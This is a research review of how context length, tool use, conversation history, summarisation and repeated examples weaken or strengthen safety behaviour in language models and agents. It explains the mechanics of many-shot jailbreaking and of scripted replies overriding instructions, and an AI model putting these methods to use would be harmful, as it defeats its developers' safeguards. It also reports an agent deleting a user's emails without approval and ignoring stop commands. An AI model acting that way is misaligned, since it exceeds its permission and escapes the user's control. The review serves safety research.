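| π0, different objects | 97.5 | 94.8 | 85.9 | 84.9 |
| UniAct, different positions | 79.0 | 61.5 | 61.5 | 50.5 |

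According to the paper's abstract, a model can lose less than 10 per cent with random text but around 50 per cent with similar text of the same length. This fits LLARP well but not the other models. OpenVLA lost 34 points with a short random remark, and UniAct did equally badly with both kinds of text. The longer random remarks had only 7 to 10 words, yet in three of these four cases they did more damage than the short phrases about location.

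LLARP's figures in the main results need a small correction. Moskalenko and colleagues say they averaged the results for words placed before and after the command, but LLARP's figures are identical to those for words placed before it. The true averages would be 92.0 per cent for short random remarks and 52.6 per cent for phrases about location, a contrast almost as large as the one reported.

LLARP's mistakes suggest why added text disrupts an agent more when it resembles the command. In one test, the robot was told to find a lid and move it to a table, and the added phrase mentioned an apple on the sofa. The robot went to the sofa and then picked up a series of wrong objects, so the extra words had acted as a competing instruction. This fits the softmax formula, because text that resembles the command is more likely to score highly and take weight away from it. A few such words could therefore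 disrupt the agent as much as a far longer passage about something else.

*No More, No Less* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that work through a computer's command line. The agents followed irrelevant instructions that merely resembled part of their work. The share of runs in which agents followed the instruction rose by 9 to 19 percentage points when it was placed next to a piece of useful information.

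The position of the irrelevant text had no consistent effect on the robots. OpenVLA completed 75 per cent of one group of tasks when a short random remark came before the command and 58 per cent when it came after. LLARP, by contrast, completed 46.2 per cent of tasks when a phrase about location came before the command and 58.9 per cent when it came after. π0 often did about equally well either way. Testing only one position could therefore give the wrong impression of how an agent handles irrelevant text.

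The command-line and robot experiments measured whether a model did what its user wanted, not whether it refused to do harm. But they show that a few well-matched words can disrupt an agent, so Hadeliya and colleagues' tests with gibberish and novels are a poor guide to how agents behave in a real context full of emails, code and tool results.

### Tool use in newer models

The four agents in the padded study used models from 2025, and no one seems to have repeated the test on the leading models of 2026. The closest evidence comes from *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on harmful requests that combined a question with an image. Each model answered once without tools and once with tools for enlarging the image, reading text in it, labelling its contents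 and running code.

Every model refused harmful requests less often when it had tools. On average, the share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse rose from 32.3 to 38.0 per cent. The increase was smallest for GPT-5.4, from 14.6 to 16.8 per cent, and largest for GLM-5V-Turbo, from 38.7 to 51.3 per cent. The wording of the prompts explained little of the effect. For five commercial models, tools raised the failure rate by 3.8 percentage points with a minimal prompt and by 4.2 with a more structured one.

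Takehi and colleagues suggest dilution as one cause, since tool results make the original request a smaller part of the context. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, they found that the model was more likely to fail the more tools it called, and almost never failed when it called none.

The link between more tool calls and more failures is weaker evidence for dilution than it seems, because the model decides how many calls to make. A model that recognises a harmful request at once will refuse without calling any tools, so the low failure rate at zero calls is almost guaranteed. A model that has decided to help will make as many calls as the work requires. The number of calls may therefore be a result of the decision to help, not its cause.

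In a second test, repeating the request and the image just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6 per cent on average. If this is a relative change, it amounts to about 3 percentage points, or half the increase that came with the tools. Repetition makes the request a larger share of the context, but it also puts the request closer to the answer and gives the model a second chance to consider it. Repeating the request to models without tools would show how much of the improvement comes from that second chance.

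A third experiment counts somewhat against dilution. Models could use only the zoom tool, and in one version it was a fake that always returned the original image. The models failed to refuse 34.0 per cent of requests with the real tool and 34.2 per cent with the fake one. If they had been losing track of a danger in the image, seeing the whole image again should have helped, but it didn't. This evidence is limited because the written part of the request still became a smaller share of the context.

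Another possible cause is that tools direct a model's effort towards describing what it sees. Even among requests that the models refused both with and without tools, 52.3 per cent of the answers with tools began by describing the image, compared with about 19 per cent without. This suggests that examining an image can lead a model to give safety less priority, even when the context contains little text. But the experiment included no harmless requests, so we can't tell whether tools made the models worse at recognising harm or more inclined to answer everything.

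Text from an agent's own past work may have a similar effect to padding. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) studied office assistants and tool-using agents that kept memories of ordinary tasks, with nobody trying to mislead them. Both broke rules more often than agents without memory, and the violations increased as the memories accumulated. Changing the order of the earlier tasks made no difference, so the cause seems to be their content. The study attributes the problem partly to diluted attention in the tool-using agents, but to information carried over from unrelated work in the office assistants. However, some agents refuse harmful requests more often after a series of harmless tasks.

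## Do safeguards weaken over a long conversation or working session?

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a statement about people who turn to ChatGPT in acute distress, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

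OpenAI wrote that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. The model's parameters don't change during a conversation, so this can only mean that the training has less influence on later answers. OpenAI didn't quantify the weakening in that statement, or say whether it comes from the number of messages or from what the user says in them.

### Measurements by OpenAI

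Two months later, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its latest models stayed over 95 per cent reliable in a new test of long conversations that were likely to go wrong. It didn't say how long the conversations were or what counted as reliable. On a separate set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 complied with the company's policies 91 per cent of the time. The long conversations scored higher, which suggests that the two tests differed in difficulty or scoring, so they can't show how conversation length affects the models' behaviour.

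In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that an update had improved "safe-response performance" in long conversations where the risk became clear only gradually. The improvement was 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm and 16 per cent for harm to others. The company gave no starting rates. For suicide and self-harm, if the 50 per cent was a relative increase, at most 67 per cent of responses were safe before the update. If it meant 50 percentage points, at most 50 per cent were. The starting rate could have been higher only if OpenAI meant that unsafe responses fell by half. The test was deliberately hard, so these limits are a poor guide to ordinary use, but they do suggest that the earlier figure of "over 95 per cent" did not show the problem was solved.

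An outside test from the same month had similar results. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the company Mpathic had clinicians design conversations to test six major models. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide, but they struggled when signs of risk were subtle or emerged over a long conversation.

By September 2026, OpenAI was using a second model to play a distressed user who responds to the tested model's replies. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in these extended conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The score is the share of all the model's messages that comply with policy. This is a fair measure of overall safety, but it can hide a decline during the conversation. A model that always gives 19 safe replies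 and then a dangerous one scores 95 per cent, the same as a model that makes equally few mistakes but spreads them evenly across the conversation. A separate score for each position in the conversation would distinguish the two models.

### Measurements by Anthropic

Anthropic scores whole conversations instead. In a post on user well-being, published around the time of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported results for both single messages and longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, has similar figures for child safety. None of the results in this table involved a system prompt.

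| Model and subject | Single messages handled well | Conversations handled well | Replies that would explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, self-harm | 97.2% | 56% | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, self-harm | 98.7% | 78% | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, self-harm | 98.6% | 86% | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, child safety | 99.9% | 84% | 174 |

The calculation in the last column tests whether the number of replies alone could explain the gap. In the system card, a conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately throughout, so a longer conversation has more chances to fail even if the model never gets worse. If a model handles a share p of single messages well and its mistakes are independent, it gets through n replies without a mistake with probability pⁿ. For Claude Opus 4.5, 0.986¹¹ is about 0.86, so eleven equally risky replies would produce the whole gap.

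This could account for much of the difference in the self-harm tests, if those tests used the same scoring rule. It can't account for the difference in child safety, because a test conversation is very unlikely to have 174 replies. Something about the child safety conversations must have made individual replies more likely to fail.

Worse results in these longer conversations may have causes other than length. The simulated users have a persona, an aim and a set of tactics, and they try to steer the model gradually towards harm, which a single harmful message does not do. In some of the child safety conversations, the model accepted an academic or protective reason for a question and then went into too much detail. In the self-harm conversations, a model can also fail by refusing too much or by pressing helplines on the user too insistently.

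Anthropic's policy experts also read the conversations and found that the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. The second pattern comes closer to a safeguard weakening over time, because the model had recognised the problem earlier in the same conversation. The experts didn't find these patterns everywhere, and the model still declined the most harmful steps. But Anthropic says in the system card that the model's ability to sustain a judgement through a long conversation still needs work. Scores for whole conversations have not improved steadily between recent models. In the Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic describes the model's behaviour over several turns as in line with Claude Opus 4.8's, but also notes that Opus 5's answers were longer and more detailed than they should be in some discussions of harm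 reduction.

In one of the earlier tests, Anthropic took real conversations in which users had talked about mental health struggles or self-harm, some of them handled badly by older Claude models, and had newer models continue from the middle. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 73 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1 36 per cent. A model reads the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, so this tests the influence of earlier bad replies more than the effect of length.

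### Instruction drift

A safeguard may also weaken through instruction drift, in which the model stops following an instruction given at the start of the conversation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* by giving two chatbots different system prompts, letting them talk to each other and checking whether each still followed its own instructions. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly within eight rounds. Li and colleagues linked the drift to a decline in attention to the system prompt as the dialogue grew.

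Both models are now several generations old, and some newer results show models continuing to follow instructions well. Every conversation on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, begins with a system prompt that includes safety guidance. With this prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 handled 100 per cent of the child safety conversations appropriately, compared with 84 per cent without it. Anthropic found that the prompt also improved results in other areas, particularly suicide and self-harm. If the model had stopped following the prompt after a few rounds, users who reveal their aims gradually should have been able to get around it. However, these conversations may be much shorter than those OpenAI was worried about in 2025.

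The kind of instruction also seems to matter. Gamage's study of agents and formatting rules found that agents followed bans less reliably as contexts grew, but kept following requirements. A possible reason is that following a requirement adds examples of the rule to the context. If every report has to contain an incident number, each finished report shows the model the rule again, whereas obeying a ban on bullet points adds no text that mentions them. Many safety instructions are bans, such as a rule against deleting files without permission, so tests of instructions that require a visible style or persona may overestimate how well safety instructions last.

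Average scores can also make drift look more gradual than it is. Suppose a model follows its instructions for a while in each conversation and then stops completely, at a different point each time. The average compliance rate will decline smoothly, even though the change was abrupt in every conversation. A developer would need the individual transcripts to know whether a reminder every 20 turns would come before the model stops complying.

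### The cold-start study

Isolating the effect of conversation history requires making the same harmful request after short and long stretches of harmless conversation, which none of these tests does. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) ran this comparison on agents in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*. All seven agents they tested were least safe at the very start of a session, contrary to the concern that safeguards weaken as sessions get longer.

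The benchmark has 16 simulated workplaces, such as a bank, an email account and a hospital's records system, each with three to eight tools. It contains 400 threats, which are user requests to do harm with those tools, such as committing fraud or violating someone's privacy. Before each threat, the agent completed 0, 1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20 ordinary tasks, such as checking a balance or reading an email, drawn at random from the same workplace. The agent carried out these tasks by calling the tools, and all the calls and results stayed in its context. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the full record and judged whether the agent had done harm or meant to.

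The table gives the percentage of threats that each agent handled safely, averaged over three runs. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much less often each agent responded unsafely after 20 tasks than after none.

| Model | No tasks | 1 task | 5 tasks | 20 tasks | Fall in unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7 | 38.8 | 55.1 | 57.8 | 55% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6 | 46.2 | 53.2 | 61.9 | 50% |
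| Qwen3-4B | 44.1 | 45.6 | 57.6 | 72.5 | 51% |
| Qwen3-30B | 59.1 | 62.2 | 74.8 | 79.1 | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1 | 60.2 | 62.8 | 67.4 | 30% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 61.8 | 67.7 | 72.0 | 75.0 | 35% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 82.9 | 87.7 | 90.0 | 91.8 | 52% |

The gains range from 9 to 52 percentage points and are largest for the models that were least safe to begin with. Ordinary work also helped Gemma-4-26B, which was already better protected. It started at 83 per cent, so it had little room to gain in points, but its unsafe responses still fell by half, about the same proportion as for the two Llama models.

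The two Llama models made more than half of their safety gains after a single task, while Qwen3-4B barely changed at first and was still improving at 20 tasks. Safety sometimes fell as tasks were added, although Sun and colleagues describe the increase as monotonic. Gemma-4-26B, for example, dropped by about two points between one and three tasks. These dips are small compared with the overall trend.

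The judge may have made the agents look safer by overlooking harm in long records, since it read the full record, which is much longer after 20 tasks. The control conditions described below count against this. When the history consisted of random text, Qwen3-30B's safety score fell slightly, which is hard to explain if longer records tend to raise the score. Showing the judge only the last task would rule out this effect.

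### What in the history makes agents safer

Sun and colleagues tested which part of the history affected safety by changing the user's requests, the agent's replies or both. They replaced the original text with random text or removed it, and in one version they replaced every reply with a short agreeable sentence. The table shows the percentage-point change in safety from no history to 20 rounds of history for four of the models.

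| History before the threat | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real requests, real replies | +38 | +14 | +13 | +9 |
| Real requests, agreeable replies | +61 | +17 | +14 | +7 |
| Real requests, random replies | +56 | +23 | +19 | +11 |
| Real requests, empty replies | +51 | +6 | +13 | +6 |
| Random requests, real replies | +2 | +20 | +8 | +2 |
| Empty requests, real replies | +24 | +13 | +6 | 0 |
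| Random text on both sides | +12 | +24 | +12 | +2 |
| Nothing on either side | +33 | +12 | +2 | 0 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the requests matter most. Across all seven models, adding real requests to an otherwise empty history raised safety by an average of 17 points, and adding real replies raised it by 8. They suggest that a series of ordinary tasks brings out an "agent persona" that makes the model more careful. They think this persona isn't fully active at the start of a session, even though the system prompt has already told the model that it is an agent.

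The two Gemma models fit this account well, but Qwen3.5-9B doesn't. Random text on both sides made it safer than real work did, and real requests with empty replies helped it less than an empty history did. Llama-3.3-70B's safety rose 33 points after 20 empty rounds, most of what it gained from real work. Qwen3-30B's safety fell by 2 points with random text on both sides and by 10 with empty rounds. There may be several mechanisms, and their importance evidently varies by model.

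A simpler possibility is that a harmful request may stand out more after ordinary ones. A request to empty a customer's account looks more out of place after ten requests to check a balance than on its own. This contrast would explain why the requests matter more than the replies in most models, but not why empty rounds help. Researchers could test the explanation by taking the ordinary tasks from a different workplace, which would still show the model acting as an agent but with less contrast.

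Sun and colleagues also recorded the models' hidden states at the first token of the agent's response to each threat and reduced them to two dimensions. A straight line could then separate safe from unsafe outcomes with over 90 per cent accuracy. With no history, most of the points lay on the unsafe side. As the number of tasks in the history grew, the same threats moved to the safe side.

They call this mechanistic evidence, but the analysis shows only that the decision changes and when, not how the earlier tasks change it. A model has largely settled whether it will refuse or call a tool by the first token of its response, so its hidden state ought to predict the outcome. The accuracy is also less impressive for the safest model, Gemma-4-26B. It acted safely in 88 per cent of all cases, so a rule that always predicted "safe" would be right nearly as often.

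### Greater safety or greater reluctance?

Sun and colleagues checked whether the agents could still use their tools, because an agent that has stopped using them can't misuse them. Agents with a history of real work still could. On BFCL, a test that requires several tool calls in sequence, no model's score changed by more than 5 points after 20 tasks. On a second test, API-Bank, the changes ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 8.

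The histories with agreeable replies lowered scores much more. On API-Bank, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 78 to 50 per cent and Qwen3-30B from 88 to 65 per cent. The agents had apparently learnt from the context to answer in plain text instead of using the tools, so some of the extra safety in this condition probably comes from lost ability. Llama-3.3-70B is an exception, as it became far safer and lost only 2 or 3 points on the two tests.

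These checks also rule out a general tendency to refuse, since an agent that turned down ordinary work would have failed both tests. They don't rule out over-refusal of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a bank manager's request to freeze a customer's account. Sun and colleagues report over-refusal for a different method, in which the agent first sees examples of refusals, but not in their main results for ordinary work. In signal detection terms, they measured how often agents refuse harmful requests (H) but not how often agents refuse borderline harmless ones (F), so we can't tell whether the agents became more discerning or just more cautious.

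Sun and colleagues used 176 harmful tasks from AgentHarm and found that safety rose by an average of 23 points after 20 ordinary tasks. Each harmful task in AgentHarm has a harmless counterpart. Running these counterparts after the same history would show how much of the gain comes from general caution.

They also ran 2,000 tests from Agent Safety Bench, where the harm is often implicit and a stricter model judges the results. The average gain was only 8 points. Even after 20 tasks, the seven agents handled between 39 and 59 per cent of these tests safely. The smaller effect on implicit harm resembles Fu and colleagues' finding that models refuse a harmful aim far more reliably when it is stated openly than when they have to infer it.

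### Reconciling the results

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the earlier text. When Hadeliya and colleagues padded agents' contexts with unrelated text, refusals rose in one agent and fell in another. Sun and colleagues' random histories had similarly mixed effects. Only a history of related work made every agent safer. In the developers' tests, a simulated user spends the earlier turns preparing for the harmful request. The same model could easily become more careful after 20 honest tasks but less careful after 20 messages designed to weaken its safeguards.

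The two studies also differ greatly in the amount of text. Sun and colleagues measure length in tasks rather than tokens. If a task and its tool results take up 1,000 tokens, which is only a guess, 20 tasks come to 20,000 tokens. Hadeliya and colleagues saw severe losses of ability at 100,000 tokens. An agent's safety could therefore rise over the first hour and fall later in the day, which would be consistent with both studies. A version of the cold-start test with several hundred tasks could settle this, provided it also tracked the agents' scores on harmless work.

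Sun and colleagues tested only open models of modest size in the cold-start study. They left out commercial models because of the cost, and because companies' filters can block harmful requests before they reach the model. Commercial models may have a smaller gap or none. Those that already refuse nearly every explicit request could not show much improvement.

All of the threats were also harmful requests from the user, and each one arrived as the latest message. The pump agent's problem is different, because nobody asks it to do harm and it has to notice one reading among hundreds. *Remembering More, Risking More* found that when nobody was trying to misuse them, agents with memories of ordinary tasks broke rules more often. This is compatible with the cold-start result, because a history of routine work may make an agent both quicker to recognise a harmful request and more likely to carry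 over habits that don't suit the current task.

### Compaction

In very long sessions, a safety instruction can disappear during compaction, when an agent replaces its earlier messages with a summary to save space. The summary is usually a small fraction of the original length, so the model that writes it has to select what to keep.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described on social media how OpenClaw had deleted her emails without permission. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to accounts such as email. Yue had asked it to go through her inbox and suggest what to delete or archive, but to do nothing without her approval. This had worked well on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent began deleting messages and continued when she told it from her phone to stop, so she had to run to her computer to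 end the process. By her account, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction.

If she is right, this was truncation rather than dilution. The instruction was no longer in the context, so even a model with perfect attention would have done the same. But this is a single case that she diagnosed afterwards, and only the text the agent received just before the first deletion could confirm her diagnosis. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her messages telling it to stop, since those were new. Perhaps the software didn't pass them on until the agent had finished its current task.

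Compaction can also weaken an instruction without removing it. "Suggest what to delete, but wait for my approval" might become "the user wants to clean up her inbox", which is accurate but omits the need for approval. Repeated compaction adds to the risk because each new summary is based on the previous one and can't restore what that one left out. If each summary had a hypothetical 95 per cent chance of keeping a rule, the rule would have only about a 60 per cent chance of remaining after ten summaries. The true rate will depend on the model, its instructions for summarising and how prominent the rule was.

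ChatGPT's "safety summaries" provide some evidence of how well models summarise safety-relevant text, although they have a different purpose. They are short notes on worrying earlier conversations, kept so that ChatGPT can take those conversations into account later. In more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI gave the notes an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A specially trained model writes these notes, which cover only safety. A general summary of a day's work has to cover everything else as well, so it would probably preserve safety information less reliably.

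A controlled test of compaction would be fairly simple. An experimenter could stop an agent just before the summary and copy the session, then continue one copy from the summary and the other from the full text. Both would face the same chance to break the rule. A third copy, given the summary plus the original wording of the rule, would show whether the missing rule caused any difference.

Compaction can remove the record of ordinary tasks an agent has completed, along with the safety rule. Sun and colleagues recommend that developers have agents complete a few such tasks before users interact with them and keep the record in the context. If the record itself makes agents safer, replacing it with a summary could undo some of that benefit mid-session, even if the summary preserved every instruction.

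## Can repeated examples in the context overrule a safety instruction?

Repeated examples can overrule a simple instruction in most language models, and sometimes two or three are enough. The evidence that they can also overrule safety training is older and harder to interpret, and most of it comes from deliberate attacks.

Both effects depend on in-context learning, the tendency of models to pick up patterns from their context without retraining. If a context contains ten English words, each followed by its French translation, a model will usually translate an eleventh word without being asked.

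Models can pick up bad habits in the same way. If the pump agent has dismissed sixty false warnings, its log is evidence that the sensor is unreliable, but it also contains sixty examples of ignoring a warning. If the engineer replaced the sensor and told the agent, the old warnings would not be evidence about the new sensor, but the sixty examples would still be in the context.

### Scripted replies against an instruction

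In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) measured how many examples it takes to overrule an instruction. Each conversation starts with an instruction to answer every question in a certain way, such as always replying "USA". A number of questions follow, with replies that the researchers wrote but presented as the model's own. These replies all break the instruction in the same way, such as by saying "EU". The model then answers one more question itself.

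They tested 13 models with between 1 and 50 scripted replies. Five of the instructions asked for a fixed word or sentence. Eight asked for full replies of a certain kind, such as a translation into Russian where the scripted replies were in French, or code in JavaScript where they were in Python. (Three more instructions, tested on only three models, bring the total to 16.)

The table shows how often eight of the models followed the instruction, averaged over all numbers of scripted replies. It also gives the number of scripted replies at which each model's rate first fell to 50 per cent or lower.

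| Model | Fixed replies: followed | Fell to half at | Full replies: followed | Fell to half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
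| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

With fixed replies, nine of the 13 models had fallen to half or lower by the third scripted reply. The averages overstate how well the models did in longer conversations, because half of the tested lengths had eight scripted replies or fewer. With full replies, for example, Llama 3.1 averaged 57 per cent but was close to zero at 50 scripted replies.

Llama 3.3 is the main exception. It still followed fixed-reply instructions 95 per cent of the time after 50 scripted replies, and Camassa and Shiller have no firm explanation. Size doesn't explain it, because Hermes-4 70B has about as many parameters and averaged 2 per cent. General ability didn't predict resistance to fixed replies either.

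The experiment has no control for length, but this hardly matters for the early failures. Three short questions with one-word answers add perhaps 100 tokens, far too few for dilution or distance to have much effect. The cause of the slower declines with full replies is less clear, because 50 rounds of code or translation make a much longer context.

None of the instructions concerned safety, and all of them were in the user's first message. Developers often train models to give the system prompt more weight than a user's message, so it might take more examples to overrule a safety rule in the system prompt.

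### Why some instructions hold out longer

Most models resisted the scripted replies better when they had to write full answers. To find out why, Camassa and Shiller added two tasks. In one, the model had to read each question but answered in one word. In the other, it ignored the question and wrote a few varied sentences. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction 17 per cent of the time on the one-word task, and 79 and 94 per cent of the time on two versions of the varied-sentence task. Gemma-3 27B showed the same pattern with smaller differences.

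They conclude that varied replies protect the instruction, probably because identical short replies are the easiest pattern to copy. Llama 3.3's rate instead fell from 93 per cent on the one-word task to 51 and 73 per cent on the varied one. They call it a partial exception because it was already near 100 per cent and had little room to improve, but that can't explain a fall. For most models, though, a log in which the agent writes "pressure normal, continuing" every minute is probably close to the worst case.

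The content of the instruction mattered a great deal for some models. Claude Opus 4.6 followed fixed-reply instructions 87 per cent of the time when the required reply was true or in line with its training, such as saying that it loves being helpful. When the instruction and the scripted replies were swapped, it followed the instruction only 6 per cent of the time. The average gap across all models was 12 percentage points. A rule against helping with serious crime may survive many contrary examples, because it has much more training behind it than a rule to stop a pump at 8 bar does.

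Reasoning before answering helped both models tested this way. GPT-5.2 rose from 17 to 64 per cent with fixed replies and from 57 to 92 per cent with full replies. (The 17 per cent comes from a separate comparison and differs from the 10 per cent in the main results.) Hermes-4 rose from 2 to 68 per cent with fixed replies and from 4 to 60 per cent with full replies.

Hermes-4's written reasoning also shows two ways of failing. In one case, it concluded that the user must have wanted French all along, since all the earlier answers were in French. This is a reasonable guess, because a user who wanted Russian would probably have complained. An engineer who never objects when an agent ignores a warning gives the agent similar evidence. In another case, the model identified the conflict and decided to answer "USA" but then answered "EU", which no inference about the user's wishes can explain.

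If models mostly follow the pattern because they misjudge what the user wants, telling them about the scripted replies should help. It helped five of the six models, including Gemma-3 12B, which rose from 14 to 54 per cent, but Llama 3.3 fell from 100 to 52 per cent. Camassa and Shiller attribute this fall to noise from small samples, but even with only 15 trials in each condition, chance would rarely produce so large a fall. Llama 3.3's result reduced the average gain to 8 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero with six models.

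Asking a model to predict what it will do can change its behaviour. Asking for a prediction just before the last question raised GPT-5.2's rate of following fixed-reply instructions from 10 to 33 per cent, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 41 to 14 per cent.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) was the first large-scale demonstration that examples could overrule safety training. It describes a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse) that fills the context with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Claude 2.0 still refused after a handful of examples, but beyond a certain number, harmful answers became more and more common, up to the limit of 256 examples.

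*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reports that the attack's effectiveness followed a power law up to hundreds of examples. The paper measures effectiveness with the negative natural logarithm of the harmful answer's probability, so a lower score means the model is more likely to give that answer. Under a power law, each doubling of the number of examples multiplies this score by the same factor.

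In the following invented case, the score is 8 divided by the square root of the number of examples. Quadrupling the number of examples therefore halves the score.

| Examples | Score | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

The score falls smoothly, but the probability hardly moves at first and then climbs quickly. A tester who stopped at four examples would probably see only refusals and conclude that the model is safe. A smooth law can produce the rise "beyond a certain number" without a special threshold in the model.

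Anthropic found that harmless tasks follow the same kind of law, which suggests that the attack is ordinary in-context learning with harmful material. Larger models often needed fewer examples, as we would expect if they learn better from context. Training a model to refuse such inputs only increased the number of examples the attack needed.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer an explanation for the delay. In their account, a model starts with a probability for each kind of behaviour that the text might be showing and updates it with every example. In the simplest case, with two kinds of behaviour,

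odds after n examples = starting odds × rⁿ

where r is how much likelier each example is if the assistant is one that complies than if it is one that refuses. Suppose r is 3 and the model starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 that the assistant complies. Compliance becomes the likelier of the two at the ninth example. If safety training cuts the starting probability to 1 in a million, this happens at the thirteenth. A hundredfold reduction therefore costs an attacker only four more examples. Real models need many more examples than this, because each one changes the odds much less.

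Arora and colleagues fitted their curve to Llama 3.1 8B and found that training the model to follow instructions had lowered the starting probability of unsafe behaviour, but enough examples still raised it to a high level. Across seven models, a power law and two other curves fitted the data about as well, with typical errors of 16 to 17 per cent of the average value for all four, so the fit doesn't prove that the model works the way their curve assumes. They say they haven't shown that language models are Bayesian learners.

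There seem to be no published many-shot refusal rates for the leading models of 2026. Such rates would also be hard to interpret for commercial services, which may screen or alter an input before the model receives it. Anthropic reported that one such method cut the attack's success rate from 61 to 2 per cent, so a low success rate against a service is little evidence that the model itself resists the attack.

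### Separating examples from length

Hundreds of examples also make the context very long, so the length itself may have weakened the models' safety behaviour. Kim and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, in contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. They used 50 harmful requests that models had refused in a short context, and filled the space before each request with harmful examples, harmless questions and answers, ordinary prose or meaningless text.

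Harmless and meaningless text weakened refusals about as much as harmful examples did, and in the Llama models, harmless questions and answers consistently weakened them more. When Kim and colleagues filled the same space with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples, the attack's success depended mainly on the length of the context and hardly on the number of examples. They conclude that length is the main cause of the weakened refusals.

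This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The main runs began with an adversarial instruction that pushed the model towards harmful answers. With a plain instruction, the models mostly resisted, and their resistance weakened only near the greatest length tested. The experiments therefore show that filler can help an adversarial instruction succeed, but not that filler alone undoes safety training.

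The sharpest rise also came close to the limit of the models' context windows. Arora and colleagues excluded the last tenth of the window from their own data because many models performed worse there, so a general loss of ability near the limit may account for part of the rise. When the context held questions and answers, success peaked early, at 512 to 1,024 tokens, then fell and rose again as the context grew.

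The comparison of 128 with 2,048 examples has a problem too. Because the total length was equal, each of the 128 examples was about 16 times as long, and Arora and colleagues' small experimental models learned more from longer examples. A few long examples could therefore have the same effect as many short ones, even if the examples alone caused it.

Harmless questions and answers show an assistant answering every request, so they are not neutral filler either. Meaningless prose contains no such examples, so its effect is the study's best evidence that length matters, or at least that something other than examples does.

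Harmful examples may have two opposing effects in a model with safety training. They demonstrate compliance, but they also make the danger obvious. This would explain what Kim and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. Before its developers trained it to follow instructions and refuse harm, the model responded more to harmful examples than to harmless ones, as in-context learning predicts. After the training, harmful examples worked less well and harmless ones worked better. Records of an agent ignoring routine warnings contain no obviously dangerous material, so they would demonstrate a bad habit without alerting the model to it.

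A cleaner design keeps the context length constant and changes only what the examples show. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this with simple arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. In each round, the model looked up the value of a word in a list and added it to a running total. They rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured its accuracy at round 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added the right amount to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

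In an addition task, models were less accurate at round 100 when more of the earlier answers in the context were wrong. Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was lower at round 100 than at the start, so context length and earlier errors each reduced accuracy. Larger models were no less affected by earlier errors, but models that reasoned before answering were not affected. Addition errors aren't safety failures, but the same method would also work for studying ignored warnings.

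### Agents that continue a bad record

In agents, repeated examples seem to matter more than context length. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a simulated share portfolio. The system prompt set a goal of low carbon emissions but told the agent to pursue profit for a while first. The longer this first phase lasted, the more trouble most agents had switching back to the emissions goal.

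When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token, most of the difficulty disappeared. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its own replies with random strings, departures from the goal increased with the number of random replies. The second result is weaker because an agent that copies random strings can't trade, so it receives the worst possible score and appears to have abandoned its goal when it has only stopped working. Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive, and the four models they tested date from 2024.

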